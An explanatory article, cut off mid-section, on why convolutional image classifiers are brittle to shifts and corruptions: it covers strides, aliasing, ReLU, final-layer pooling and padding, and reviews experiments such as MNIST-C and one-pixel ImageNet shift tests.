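# Why convolutional networks remain brittle to object shifts and corruptions, and how the MNIST-C benchmark measures it

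## Convolutional classifiers and the invariance expected of them

A convolutional neural network (CNN) applies the same small filters at every position of an image. CNNs are best known for image classification, which means assigning an image one label from a fixed list. Because the filters are the same everywhere, many researchers have expected a CNN to recognise an object wherever it appears in the image, but ordinary CNNs often fail to do so. In *MNIST-C*, Mu and Gilmer (2019) tested a plain CNN, which they named Conv1, on the 10,000 handwritten digits of the MNIST test set, and it labelled 99.22% of them correctly. When they shifted the digits within the frame, keeping them legible to people, Conv1's accuracy fell to 56.33%.

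### From pixels to a label

A filter is a small grid of weights. *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998) describes LeNet-5, a digit recogniser whose first filters are five pixels wide and five high. The network lays a filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each pixel by the weight on top of it, and adds up the 25 products and a constant. The sum is large where the patch resembles the pattern in the filter, such as a corner or the end of a stroke. The network then moves the filter along by one pixel and repeats the calculation until the filter has covered the image. This operation is called convolution. The resulting grid of sums, called a feature map, records where one feature occurs in the image.

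LeNet-5's first layer has six filters, which produce six feature maps. The layer contains 122,304 connections but only 156 adjustable numbers (six filters with 25 weights and one constant each), because all positions in a map share the same weights. Training produces the filters by starting from random weights and gradually adjusting them to reduce the error on labelled examples.

A nonlinear function follows each convolution. Most modern networks use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. LeNet-5 used an S-shaped curve. Without these functions, a stack of convolutions would be equivalent to a single larger convolution.

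The next step, pooling, summarises each small neighbourhood of a feature map by its average or maximum. Designers usually combine it with a stride of s, which shrinks the map by keeping only every s-th position. LeNet-5 averages non-overlapping 2×2 blocks, a stride of 2, so a 28×28 map becomes 14×14. LeCun and colleagues wanted this loss of detail. They argued that the exact position of a stroke's end is of little use for identifying the digit and can even mislead, since it varies between writers. Convolution and pooling then alternate. By the rule of thumb in *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), each pooling step halves the height and width of the maps, and the following convolution doubles the number of maps.

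The last convolutional layer produces a stack of small feature maps, which the network has to turn into one score per label. It can do this by flattening the maps or by global average pooling, and the choice matters a great deal for shifts. Flattening writes all the maps out as one long list and gives every entry its own weight, so a corner detected at the upper left counts differently from the same corner detected in the middle. Global average pooling averages each map over all its positions, so the final layer receives one number per feature, which measures how strongly the feature is present but not where it is.

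Favoni (2025) writes in *Symmetry-preserving neural networks in lattice field theories* that a flattening layer "completely breaks the symmetry" under translation, and that most of the CNNs in the ImageNet competition, the leading image recognition contest from 2010 to 2017, did not preserve that symmetry. ResNet, the 2015 winner, used global average pooling instead of flattening. LeNet-5 belongs with the flattening designs, although it has no layer of that name. The filters in its last convolutional layer are 5×5, the same size as their input maps, so each filter fits in only one place and has a separate weight for every position.

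### Equivariance and invariance

Two properties are easy to confuse here. Write A for an image, g for a shift and f for whatever the network computes. Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs*, define them as follows:

- f is equivariant if f(g(A)) = g(f(A)): when the input shifts, the output shifts by the same amount.
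- f is invariant if f(g(A)) = f(A): when the input shifts, the output stays the same.

A digit classifier should be invariant to shifts, meaning that it gives a 7 the same label wherever the 7 appears in the image. Convolution is equivariant, meaning that shifting its input shifts its output by the same amount. For example, take a row of eight pixels with a two-pixel bar near the middle, where the bar's pixels are 1 and the rest are 0. A filter that subtracts from each pixel its left neighbour outputs 1 at the start of the bar and −1 just after its end. If the bar moves one pixel to the right, both of these outputs also move one pixel to the right.

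| Step | Original | Shifted one pixel to the right |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 0 0 1 1 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 1 1 0 0 0 |
| After the filter | 0 0 1 0 −1 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 1 0 −1 0 0 |
| After ReLU | 0 0 1 0 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 0 |
| Global average | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Flattening, with weight 8 on the third place and 0 elsewhere | 8 | 0 |

The feature map is equivariant because its 1 moved one place with the bar, and the global average is invariant because it stayed the same. The flattened score is neither. A network trained with the bar only in its original place could learn exactly such weights, since no training example would penalize them.

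In *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, Azulay and Weiss (2018) give a general argument for shift invariance. Let r(x) be the response of a feature detector at position x. If r moves along with the image, the sum of r(x) over all x is the same for an image and its shifted copy, because both sums contain the same terms. A CNN with a stride of 1 throughout and global average pooling at the end therefore gives the same output when a pattern shifts, as long as nothing leaves the frame. Larger strides mean this invariance is no longer guaranteed, because they can cause aliasing, the distortion that occurs when a signal is sampled too coarsely to capture its detail.

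A toy experiment in *Introduction to Computer Vision* supports this for the final layer. The task is to tell a plus sign from a circle in 16×16-pixel images. The shape is near the centre in the training images and near the corners in the test images. A CNN with global max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each map instead of the mean, lost no accuracy on the new positions. However, the task is easy because it has only two clean shapes on an empty background.

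In *Learning Translation Invariance in CNNs*, Biscione and Bowers (2020) trained VGG16, a large, widely used CNN with a flattening layer, from random weights on items shown at a single location. The network recognised the items accurately only at that location. When it was first trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, it recognised them at nearly every location. Training can therefore provide a tolerance to shifts that the architecture lacks.

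Azulay and Weiss distinguish between full and partial invariance to shifts. A fully invariant system gives the same output for any pattern and its shifted copy. A partially invariant system does so only for patterns that appeared in its training set or resemble something in it. A designer can hope for full invariance from the architecture but can count only on partial invariance from training examples.

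### Where the expectation came from

The hope for shift invariance is older than the name "convolutional network". Fukushima (1980) was motivated in *Neocognitron* by the fact that most character-reading machines of the day were sensitive to position. Each character had to be moved to a standard place before recognition could start, and noise or distortion made that step unreliable. Fukushima's earlier network, the cognitron, treated the same pattern at two positions as two different patterns.

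The neocognitron alternates layers of two cell types, following a model of the visual nervous system by the physiologists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel. S-cells detect features. All the S-cells in one plane have the same input weights and differ only in the area they cover, which amounts to convolution. Each C-cell responds strongly if at least one S-cell in a neighbouring group does, so it stays active when the pattern shifts slightly. Pooling has the same role in later networks. Three such pairs of layers reduce a 16×16 input to 24 single cells, each of which covers the whole image.

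Fukushima simulated this network and presented the digits 0 to 4 to it, 20 times each. Each digit came to activate only one cell of the last layer, and the response was "not affected by the pattern's position at all". This is weak evidence about the architecture, because there were only five patterns and Fukushima shifted them at random during training. The simulation therefore does not separate the effect of the wiring from that of the training, though he remarks that learning is generally easier when the position is fixed. With all ten digits, the network succeeded only after careful tuning.

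LeCun and his co-workers at AT&T kept the alternating layers and trained them by back-propagation, which calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the error. They again had a practical reason to want tolerance to shifts. LeNet-5 was part of a commercial system that processed millions of bank cheques a month, and software that splits a handwritten amount into digits leaves them at varying heights and sizes.

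The 1998 paper is not quite consistent about how much tolerance the design provides. LeCun and colleagues write in one passage that repeating weights across the image means shift invariance is "automatically obtained". They then write that the same design ensures only "some degree" of it, and later call fully invariant recognition "still an elusive goal". They estimated that LeNet-5 could cope with vertical shifts of up to about half the height of a character. They illustrated the estimate with characters the network had recognised correctly but gave no error rate for displaced digits, so there is no figure to compare with Conv1's 56.33%.

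Biscione and Bowers attribute the spread of the strong version to the confusion of equivariance with invariance. As one example, they quote the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who wrote in 2018 that convolution lets networks "innately capture a property known as translational invariance". In 2026, Alabau-Bosque and colleagues still described the assumption as widespread.

### MNIST and its centred digits

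The same group made MNIST, the dataset on which Conv1 was trained. It consists of grey-scale images of single handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels, with 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. The images come from two collections of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, one written by Census Bureau employees and the other by high-school students. The employees' digits were much cleaner and easier to recognise, and the institute had intended them for training and the students' digits for testing. LeCun and colleagues mixed the two collections because they thought the result of an experiment should not depend on which samples were used for testing.

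LeCun, Cortes and Burges also standardised the size and position of every digit. According to the data set's home page, *THE MNIST DATABASE*, they scaled each digit to fit a box of 20×20 pixels without changing its proportions, then placed the centre of mass of its pixels at the centre of the 28×28 field. Some variation in position remains, since the centre of mass of a 7 is not the middle of its outline. This affects classifiers that compare images pixel by pixel, whose error rates improve, according to the same page, when the outline is centred instead. However, no digit in MNIST lies in a corner or against an edge.

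MNIST's makers ensured that different people wrote the training and test digits. A good score therefore shows that a classifier can handle unfamiliar handwriting, but not that it can handle unfamiliar positions, because the test digits were centred in the same way as the training digits. LeNet-5 reached an error rate of 0.95% on this test, but a network whose final weights depended heavily on position could do just as well. Conv1's accuracy collapsed on displaced digits and recovered to 99.07% after further training on such digits, which is consistent with that kind of dependence.

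### Shifts, corruptions and adversarial perturbations

Researchers test the stability of classifiers with three kinds of altered image. A shift moves the content of the image and changes nothing else, except at the borders. A corruption, such as noise, blur or fog, alters the pixels but leaves the content recognisable, and it does not depend on the model being tested. An adversarial perturbation is tailored to one model and one image by an algorithm that searches for the most damaging change within a limit so small that a person would hardly notice it.

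An error rate on foggy digits estimates how often a model will fail on such images, while an adversarial test checks whether any failure exists within the permitted range, however unlikely it is to occur by chance. Mu and Gilmer stress that they chose their corruptions for breadth and that these "do not seek worst-case performance." They are concerned with out-of-distribution data, which comes from a different source or process than the training data. Azulay and Weiss similarly note that they applied a fixed one-pixel shift to every image and did not search for a shift that would fool the network. A high failure rate without such a search is more troubling than the same rate with one.

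These categories overlap. Mu and Gilmer include translation among the 15 corruptions of MNIST-C, so the 56.33% figure is a result about both shifts and corruptions. A shift also becomes an adversarial perturbation when a tester tries every permitted shift on an image and keeps the most harmful one. Still, success on one kind of test is a poor guide to success on the others. Three networks that Mu and Gilmer took from earlier work, all trained to withstand adversarial perturbations, made more than twice as many errors on MNIST-C as Conv1 did.

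## Why the architecture does not guarantee translation invariance

Azulay and Weiss argue that a CNN with a stride of 1 throughout and global average pooling at the end is invariant to translation (shifting), because a shift does not change the sum of a feature map. Few large networks have this form, because keeping every feature map at full size takes a lot of computation. Most use strides larger than 1, so the argument does not apply to them.

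### What a stride does to a shifted image

In the earlier example of a row of eight pixels with a two-pixel bar, the feature map after the filter and the ReLU contains a single 1, which moves one place when the bar does. Suppose the next layer has a stride of 2 and keeps only the odd-numbered places.

| Step | Original | Shifted one pixel to the right |
|---|---|---|
| Feature map | 0 0 1 0 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 0 |
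| Places 1, 3, 5 and 7 | 0 1 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 |
| Global average | 1/4 | 0 |

The stride skips the position that now holds the 1, so the network no longer detects the bar. If the bar moves by two pixels, the 1 is in the fifth position and the average is 1/4 again.

*Shiftable Multiscale Transforms* (Simoncelli, Freeman and colleagues, 1992) stated the general rule long before the current generation of CNNs. The paper studied wavelet transforms, which use convolution and subsampling to split a signal into coarse and fine components. In any system that combines these two operations, shifting the input produces a simple shift of the output only if the input shift is a multiple of every subsampling factor.

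The strides in a CNN multiply, so two layers with a stride of 2 keep every fourth position, and three keep every eighth. If the total stride is s, exact equivariance holds only when the horizontal and vertical shifts are both multiples of s, which is true of one shift in s². Azulay and Weiss give the example of InceptionResNetV2, a large ImageNet classifier with a total stride of 60, for which exact equivariance holds for one shift in 3,600. The smallest such shift is 60 pixels, a fifth of the width of the network's 299-pixel input images.

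Max pooling with a stride has the same weakness. *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (Zhang, 2019) gives the example of the row 0 0 1 1 0 0 1 1. Taking the maximum of each successive pair gives 0 1 0 1. After a circular shift of one pixel, in which the pixel pushed off one end reappears at the other, the maxima are 1 1 1 1. Global averaging does not remove the difference, since the average doubles from 1/2 to 1.

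Zhang also measured the effect in a 13-layer VGG network trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32×32-pixel photographs. He used circular shifts and let the filters wrap around the edges, so that no content was lost and any failure had to come from inside the network. Up to the first subsampling step, the feature maps moved exactly with the image. After it, they did so only for shifts by a multiple of two pixels, and each further subsampling step doubled that multiple. The network has five such steps, which brings the multiple to 32, the full width of the image. A circular shift of 32 pixels leaves the image unchanged, so the architecture does not guarantee a stable output under any shift that changes the image.

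Alabau-Bosque and colleagues found the same pattern in the accuracy of a simple digit classifier with global average pooling. They tried pooling windows of two, three and four pixels on MNIST. Accuracy peaked when the shift was a multiple of the window size and dipped in between.

### The sampling condition

A stride does no damage if the feature map is smooth enough. Smoothness can be measured by splitting the map into waves of different frequencies, its Fourier components, where high frequencies correspond to fine detail. The finest possible pattern, 1 0 1 0 1 0, completes one cycle every two pixels. Sampling it with a stride of 2 gives 1 1 1 or 0 0 0, depending on where the sampling starts, and the stripes are lost. This effect, in which sampling makes a high frequency indistinguishable from a low one, is called aliasing. It also makes wheels in films appear to turn backwards.

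According to the Shannon–Nyquist sampling theorem, samples determine the full signal if the sampling rate is at least twice the signal's highest frequency. A stride of s takes one sample every s pixels, so to meet this condition the feature map must contain no wave with a period shorter than 2s pixels. The shortest allowed period is 4 pixels for a stride of 2, and 120 pixels for InceptionResNetV2's total stride of 60. Only the broadest variations across a 299-pixel image have periods that long.

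Simoncelli and colleagues introduced the word "shiftable" for a subsampled representation that meets this condition. Azulay and Weiss apply it to CNNs. As before, r(x) is the response of a feature detector at position x. The xᵢ are the positions that the stride keeps, the sampling grid. The detector is shiftable if interpolation from the grid recovers its response at every position:

r(x) = Σᵢ B(x − xᵢ) r(xᵢ)

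Here B is a fixed interpolation function, a bump centred on each grid point that spreads that point's value over neighbouring positions. The individual samples still change when the image shifts, but no information is lost.

Azulay and Weiss prove that global pooling over the sampling grid is then invariant to every shift. The proof takes three steps.

1. Add up both sides of the definition over all positions x. The left side becomes Σₓ r(x), the sum of the full map. The right side becomes Σₓ Σᵢ B(x − xᵢ) r(xᵢ).
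2. Change the order of the sums on the right, which gives Σᵢ r(xᵢ) Σₓ B(x − xᵢ). The inner sum adds up all the values of one bump. It is the same number K wherever the bump is centred.
3. The sum of the full map therefore equals K times the sum over the grid. A shift does not change the sum of the full map, as the case without strides showed, so it cannot change the sum over the grid either.

The result also covers some changes other than shifts of the whole image, such as an object moving against a still background. It holds as long as each region moves as a unit and each detector's response and the image patch it depends on stay within one region.

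In the example with the bar, the feature map is a single spike, which contains all frequencies, including the highest, and so violates the condition badly. Azulay and Weiss describe the general case as a "part detector" that responds only when its part is exactly in the centre of its field of view. A detector with a broader response, which also responds when the part is slightly off centre, can still work with the same stride. Signal processing engineers get such broad responses by blurring a signal before subsampling it.

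### Blurring and the ReLU in a seven-pixel example

Azulay and Weiss use a small example to show why blurring before subsampling does not guarantee translation invariance in a CNN. The input is a row of seven pixels with a single 1, which moves from the fourth place to the third. The blur replaces the 1 with the values 1, 4, 6, 4, 1, centered on its position. The stride then keeps places 1, 3, 5 and 7, and a ReLU with a threshold of 5 follows. With the 1 in the fourth place, the kept values are 0, 4, 4, 0, so the ReLU outputs only zeros. After the shift they are 1, 6, 1, 0, and the 6 produces a nonzero output.

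| Step | 1 in the fourth place | 1 in the third place | Sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 | 0 0 1 0 0 0 0 | 1 and 1 |
| After the blur | 0 1 4 6 4 1 0 | 1 4 6 4 1 0 0 | 16 and 16 |
| After the stride | 0 4 4 0 | 1 6 1 0 | 8 and 8 |
| After the ReLU, max(0, x − 5) | 0 0 0 0 | 0 1 0 0 | 0 and 1 |

Because of the blur, the sums after the stride are both 8, but the ReLU then makes them differ. Azulay and Weiss print the last row as 0 0 0 0 and 0 6 0 0, with sums of 0 and 6. Those numbers would be right for a function that passes values above 5 unchanged, but a ReLU with a threshold of 5 subtracts 5 first, which turns the 6 into 1. Their argument still holds because the corrected sums, 0 and 1, also differ.

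Their description of the blurred row as shiftable is slightly too generous. The sums agree because the blur's alternate weights have equal totals, 1 + 6 + 1 and 4 + 4, so the sum is the same whichever set lands on the grid. Shiftability is a stronger property. Simoncelli and colleagues proved that a representation is shiftable if and only if shifts also leave the sum of its squared samples unchanged for every input. Here the squares total 32 before the shift and 38 after it, because the blur weakens the frequencies above the limit but does not remove all of them.

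Even perfect blurring before the stride does not protect the sum from a later ReLU. In an appendix, Azulay and Weiss repeat the example with the ideal low-pass filter, which removes every frequency above the limit and leaves the rest untouched. After the stride, one row consists of a single 1 among zeros. The other has two values of about 0.64 in the middle, with smaller positive and negative values trailing off on both sides. Both rows sum to exactly 1, but a ReLU with a threshold of, for example, 0.8 leaves a positive value in the first row and only zeros in the second.

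Azulay and Weiss show that a stride early in a network is equivalent to one at the end. Suppose a network subsamples by s and then applies further convolutions and nonlinear functions. It would produce the same output if it kept every position, spaced the weights of the later filters s pixels apart, and discarded the unwanted positions only at the end. The full-size map at the end therefore has to meet the sampling condition, including whatever the later layers have added to it.

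If the layers between the blur and the stride were linear, they would do no harm. A convolution can strengthen or weaken a frequency in its input but cannot create a new one, so it cannot restore what the blur removed. Blurring the input image once, strongly enough for the total stride, would then make every later map shiftable. A ReLU, however, does create new frequencies, because it cuts off part of a smooth curve and leaves a corner. In the seven-pixel example, subtracting 5 and applying a ReLU before the stride turns the smooth hump 0 1 4 6 4 1 0 back into a single spike, 0 0 0 1 0 0 0. The stride then either keeps the spike or skips it, as it would without the blur.

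Blurring does suffice in one arrangement, where every layer except the last has a stride of 1. A wide enough pooling window just before that last stride then guarantees a shiftable output, because no nonlinear function follows. However, such a network saves hardly any of the computation that strides are meant to save.

In *Impact of Aliasing on Generalization in Deep Convolutional Networks*, Vasconcelos, Romijnders and colleagues (2021) agree that the ReLU creates high frequencies but consider these harmless until the next subsampling step. They recommend blurring just before that step so that the network can use the detail in the meantime. This advice is reasonable for preserving information, but it is not enough for invariance to small shifts. In the seven-pixel example, the sums already differ right after the ReLU, with no further subsampling, because the new frequencies are too high for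 the coarse grid left by the first stride.

Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that some layers in a ResNet cannot learn to blur, because a convolutional layer needs filters at least two pixels wide to do so. ResNets contain skip connections, which add the input of a block of layers to its output. When a block has a stride, its skip connection usually has one too, and its filters are 1×1. These filters treat all frequencies alike, so high frequencies that reach the skip connection pass straight into the subsampling step. The network could still avoid aliasing by smoothing its feature maps in earlier layers, but the layer where the aliasing occurs cannot prevent it.

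### Aliasing in a whole layer

The seven-pixel example has one filter, whereas a real layer has dozens or hundreds, and their aliasing errors can partly cancel. Haider, Lostanlen and colleagues (2025), in *Aliasing in Convnets*, analyse this with frame theory, the branch of mathematics that deals with representing a signal by more numbers than it strictly needs. They ask how far a strided layer can amplify or weaken its input. Write ‖x‖² for the energy of a signal x, the sum of its squared values, and ‖Θx‖² for the total energy of the layer's outputs. The layer is a frame if there are two positive constants A and B such that, for every input,

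A‖x‖² ≤ ‖Θx‖² ≤ B‖x‖²

If A is much smaller than B, the layer nearly erases some inputs and greatly amplifies others. If A = B, the frame is "tight", and the layer multiplies every input's energy by the same constant.

For a layer with M filters, stride d and input length L, let ŵⱼ(k) be the response of filter j to frequency k. Haider and colleagues define the terms

Gₙ(k) = (1/d) Σⱼ ŵⱼ(k) · ŵⱼ(k − nL/d)*, for n = 0, 1, …, d − 1

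where the star marks the complex conjugate. G₀ is the layer's combined response to each frequency. The other terms measure aliasing. Frequencies that lie a multiple of L/d apart look the same after a stride of d, and Gₙ is large if the same filters respond to both. With a stride of 1 there are no such terms.

The smallest value of G₀ minus the sizes of the aliasing terms can serve as the lower energy bound A if it is positive, and the largest value of G₀ plus those sizes can serve as the upper bound B. The main theorem is that the layer is tight exactly when G₀ is the same at all frequencies and every aliasing term is zero. For small filters, if this condition holds on a signal about twice as long as the filter, it also holds for all longer signals.

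Haider and colleagues also calculated how much aliasing a layer has before training, when its weights are random. If the stride divides the filter length, the aliasing terms are zero on average. With suitable scaling, G₀ averages 1 and the variance of each term lies between 1/M and 2/M, where M is the number of filters. That range is 0.125 to 0.25 for 8 filters and about 0.004 to 0.008 for 256. A wide layer therefore starts out close to tight, but the calculation does not show whether it stays so after training.

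It would be a mistake to read "no aliasing terms" as "invariant to shifts". Consider a layer that splits its input into pairs and has two filters, one for the sum of each pair and one for the difference (left minus right). This layer is tight. Now let a two-pixel bar move by one pixel:

| | Bar within one pair | Bar across two pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Input, in pairs | 0 0, 1 1, 0 0 | 0 0, 0 1, 1 0 |
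| Sums | 0 2 0 | 0 1 1 |
| Differences | 0 0 0 | 0 −1 1 |
| Energy of sums and of differences | 4 and 0 | 2 and 2 |
| Total of the differences after ReLU | 0 | 1 |

The total energy is 4 in both cases, as the theorem requires. But half of it has moved from one feature map to the other, and after a ReLU even the pooled value of the difference map has changed. Simoncelli and colleagues had described the same problem in wavelets. The aliasing errors of the separate components cancel when the components are recombined, but each component on its own is unstable under shifts. A classifier weights each feature map separately, so the errors may not cancel.

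The frame analysis thus concerns numerical stability more than shifts. It applies to the linear part of a layer with one-dimensional filters and circular borders. It is useful here because it measures exactly, and with little computation, how much aliasing a layer's filters produce together.

### Final layers with a separate weight for each position

A network that flattens its last feature maps can lose translation invariance even without strides. Its final layer computes a score Σₓ w(x) r(x), where r(x) is the feature map's value at position x and w(x) is the weight for that position. If the map shifts by δ, the score becomes Σₓ w(x + δ) r(x). The two scores are equal for every map and every shift only if the layer learns the same weight for all positions, which makes it equivalent to global average pooling up to a constant factor.

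With position-specific weights, accuracy tends to fall as the object moves away from the positions seen in training, whereas aliasing makes accuracy rise and fall periodically because its effect depends on the remainder when the shift is divided by the stride. Alabau-Bosque and colleagues observed both patterns when they moved MNIST digits around larger frames. An ordinary VGG16, which flattens its feature maps, lost nearly all its accuracy at the worst displacements. A variant that passed only globally averaged features to its final layer lost at most about 4 percentage points on 128×128-pixel images. Its losses formed regular bands, which the researchers attribute to the pooling steps.

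### Borders and padding

Even a network with a stride of 1 and global pooling can depend on position, because the image has edges. The proof of invariance holds only if a filter has the same surroundings everywhere, which is untrue at the border. Designers usually surround each feature map with a frame of zeros, called zero padding, so that the output is as large as the input.

Kayhan and van Gemert (2020), in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*, showed that even a single-layer convolutional network can detect where an image patch is. Their network had one 5×5 filter, zero padding, a ReLU and global max pooling. It had to tell whether a patch was in the top left or the bottom right corner of an otherwise empty image. It made no errors, although an invariant network could only have guessed because the patch was identical in both cases.

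The output of global max pooling can change when an object shifts, because some filter responses fall outside the map. For example, a filter three pixels wide whose only nonzero weight is on the right responds when its centre is one place to the left of a bright pixel. If the bright pixel is at the left edge of the image, that place is outside the image, where the network never centres a filter. Global max pooling therefore yields 0 for a pixel at the left edge and 1 for a pixel anywhere else.

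Kayhan and van Gemert counted how many of a filter's weights ever pass over a given pixel. For a pixel in the interior the answer is all of them. At the edge it depends on the padding:

- Without padding the filter stays entirely inside the image, and only one of its weights reaches the outermost pixel.
- With ordinary zero padding, slightly more than half of the weights reach it.
- With circular padding, which fills the frame with pixels from the opposite edge, all of them do.
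- With "full" padding, a frame of zeros twice as wide as usual, all of them do as well.

They then tested whether a network would use this information when it had no need to. The images showed a red and a green block on a black background, and the task was to say which was on the left. In the training images, red was on the left whenever the blocks were near the top and green whenever they were near the bottom. One test set kept this arrangement and the other reversed it. A network with four convolutional layers and global max pooling gave these results:

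| Padding | Accuracy, same arrangement | Accuracy, reversed arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0% | 0.2% |
| Zeros, usual width | 99.8% | 8.4% |
| Circular | 73.7% | 73.7% |
| Zeros, full width | 89.7% | 89.7% |

With no padding or the usual padding, the network had learned the height of the blocks and almost nothing about their order. The two kinds of padding that treat all pixels equally made this shortcut impossible, but they also made the task harder. Kayhan and van Gemert attribute circular padding's lower score to the content it carries over from the opposite edge. The experiment is artificial because position predicted the class perfectly during training, but photographs contain similar, weaker regularities, such as sky at the top and sofas near the bottom. As Kayhan and van Gemert acknowledge, using position is appropriate where it truly helps to distinguish the classes.

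The influence of the border reaches far beyond the first few pixels of the image because each layer carries it further inward. Kayhan and van Gemert placed small photographs in opposite corners of a black square, surrounded the square with an ever wider black margin, and trained networks to tell the corners apart. ResNet-18, an 18-layer network, could still do this 128 pixels from the border. In a standard 224×224 ImageNet picture, no pixel is more than 112 pixels from the border. The signal may be easier to pick up against an empty black background than in a cluttered photograph.

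Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020), in *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, tested whether networks trained only to classify ImageNet photographs also encode position. They froze the networks' weights and trained a small extra layer to turn the feature maps into a fixed picture that brightens steadily from one side to the other, whatever the input showed. This is possible only if the maps contain information about where each point lies. The correlation between the output and the correct picture was 0.74 for VGG16 and 0.93 for ResNet-152, where 1 would be perfect. The extra layer applied directly to the images reached 0.01. With completely black images as input, ResNet-152 reached 0.99, so the information did not come from the content of the photographs.

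When Islam and colleagues removed the zero padding from VGG16, the correlation fell from 0.74 to 0.38. They conclude that padding is the source of the position information. Some of the drop may have another cause, since they kept weights trained with padding. A follow-up, *Position, Padding and Predictions* (2021), compared common types of padding and found that zero padding encodes the most information about absolute position.

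This is compatible with Kayhan and van Gemert's finding that their network relied most heavily on position when it had no padding, because the two experiments measure different things. On a uniform image without padding, a filter has the same input everywhere, so its map is uniform and reveals no position. Zeros at the edge break that uniformity. Removing the padding still leaves a border effect for objects, because the pixels of an object near the edge are multiplied by fewer of a filter's weights than they would be in the middle, which reveals the object's position.

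Information about an object's position can survive global pooling, even though pooling discards the position of every response. *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye* (2021) explains that the network encodes position through which feature maps respond. If one map responds only to objects near the top and another only to objects near the bottom, their averages reveal where the object was. The network that told the two corners apart needed only one map, which responded in one corner and stayed at zero in the other.

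### From a missing guarantee to actual errors

We can't predict from these arguments how often a trained network will change its answer. Whether a map is shiftable after a ReLU depends on the learned weights and thresholds as well as the architecture. In the seven-pixel example, a ReLU with a threshold of 0 instead of 5 would change nothing, because none of the values is negative, and both sums would stay at 8. A network could also learn smooth filters that avoid most aliasing, or final weights that vary little with position.

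A change in the pooled features alters the label only if it gives a different class the highest score. A network that strongly favours one class can therefore keep the same label despite considerable aliasing, while a close decision may flip after a tiny disturbance. The presence of position information is also weak evidence of errors. Islam and colleagues showed that an extra layer can extract this information from a frozen network, but not that the network's own classifier makes much use of it. Kayhan and van Gemert found that full padding made ResNets trained on ImageNet photographs more consistent under shifts, but by 2.5 percentage points at most.

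The theory predicts errors that repeat with the period of the stride as an object shifts, larger drops in accuracy for objects far from their training positions in networks that flatten their feature maps, and some dependence on the image border in almost all networks. Only tests on trained networks can establish how large these effects are.

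## Experiments that shift the image or move the object

Researchers have tested trained networks with both small and large shifts. In some experiments they move a photograph by one or a few pixels, which people can hardly see. In others they move a small object across a large, empty frame to places where it never appeared during training. Small shifts mainly test for aliasing and large ones for position-specific weights in the final layer, but neither isolates a single cause completely.

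### One-pixel changes to ImageNet photographs

Azulay and Weiss made an early systematic count of the failures, on networks that were in wide use at the time. They downloaded six trained ImageNet classifiers: VGG16 and ResNet-50 from each of two software libraries, Keras and PyTorch, InceptionResNetV2 from Keras and DenseNet-121 from PyTorch. They used 1,000 random photographs, each in two versions that differed by one pixel in position or size. They made these pairs in four ways:

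- Crop: cut a random square out of the photograph and resize it to the network's input size, usually 224×224 pixels. Then move the square one pixel diagonally and repeat.
- Black frame: shrink the photograph until its shorter side is 100 pixels, place it at random in a black 224×224 image, then move it by one pixel.
- Filled frame: do the same, but replace the black with a blend of nearby pixels from the photograph.
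- Rescaling: keep the photograph in one place in the black frame and enlarge it by one pixel, for example from 100×100 to 101×101.

Azulay and Weiss counted how often the network's top answer changed. They also measured the average change in the probability of that answer, to check that the flips were not all near ties between two classes. Five of the networks gave these results for crops and black frames:

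| Network | Top answer changed, crop | Top answer changed, black frame | Average change in probability, crop | Average change in probability, black frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 (Keras) | 5% | 11% | 0.027 | 0.03 |
| VGG16 (PyTorch) | 6.2% | 18% | 0.038 | 0.06 |
| ResNet-50 (Keras) | 14% | 29% | 0.058 | 0.093 |
| ResNet-50 (PyTorch) | 6.1% | 20% | 0.04 | 0.086 |
| DenseNet-121 (PyTorch) | 6.8% | 19% | 0.045 | 0.079 |

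The highest rate under any protocol was about 30%. The average changes in probability look small, but they can hide abrupt drops. In one example, a barely visible horizontal shift sharply lowered InceptionResNetV2's score for the correct class. Azulay and Weiss looked at examples and judged that a person could not tell the two versions of each photograph apart, but they did not test observers.

The two versions of ResNet-50 have nearly the same architecture, but one's prediction changed more than twice as often as the other's on crops. The difference probably comes from how the libraries' developers trained the networks or prepared the images. This fits the theory, in which the harm from a stride depends on the learned weights.

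Moving the crop changes the content slightly, because a thin strip of the scene disappears on one side and a new strip appears on the other. The resizing can also make the shift at the network's input slightly more or less than one pixel. The black frame avoids both problems, since every pixel of the photograph stays in view and moves by exactly one place, but the result looks unlike anything in the training set. Both protocols also change the object's distance from the border, so neither fully separates aliasing from the effects of padding.

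Azulay and Weiss trained extra classifiers on the feature maps of intermediate layers and repeated the crop test on them to find out where in the network the instability arises. With features from early layers, a one-pixel shift changed the answer less than 5% of the time, and the rate rose with depth. Aliasing would produce this pattern because the total stride grows with depth, but so do the number of nonlinear functions and how far the border's influence reaches. Azulay and Weiss attribute the instability to strides and nonlinear functions together.

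### Unfamiliar images and photographer's bias

Azulay and Weiss raise the objection that the networks were not trained on shrunken photographs in black frames, so they may fail because the images are unfamiliar, with the one-pixel shift only exposing the problem. They first reply that full invariance would also hold for unfamiliar images, so the results rule out full invariance either way. They then test how much of the effect comes from unfamiliarity.

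One test varied the size of the embedded photograph. When the photograph nearly filled the frame, at about 220 pixels, a one-pixel change altered the answer about 10% of the time. At about 100 pixels, the rate was about 30% for the more modern networks. The objection is therefore partly right, since answers are much more stable at familiar sizes, though a one-pixel change can still alter them.

Size may also matter because the network averages fewer samples over a small object, which could make aliasing worse even if the network had trained on small objects. With a total stride of 32, a photograph 220 pixels wide spans about seven positions of the last feature map, while one 100 pixels wide spans about three.

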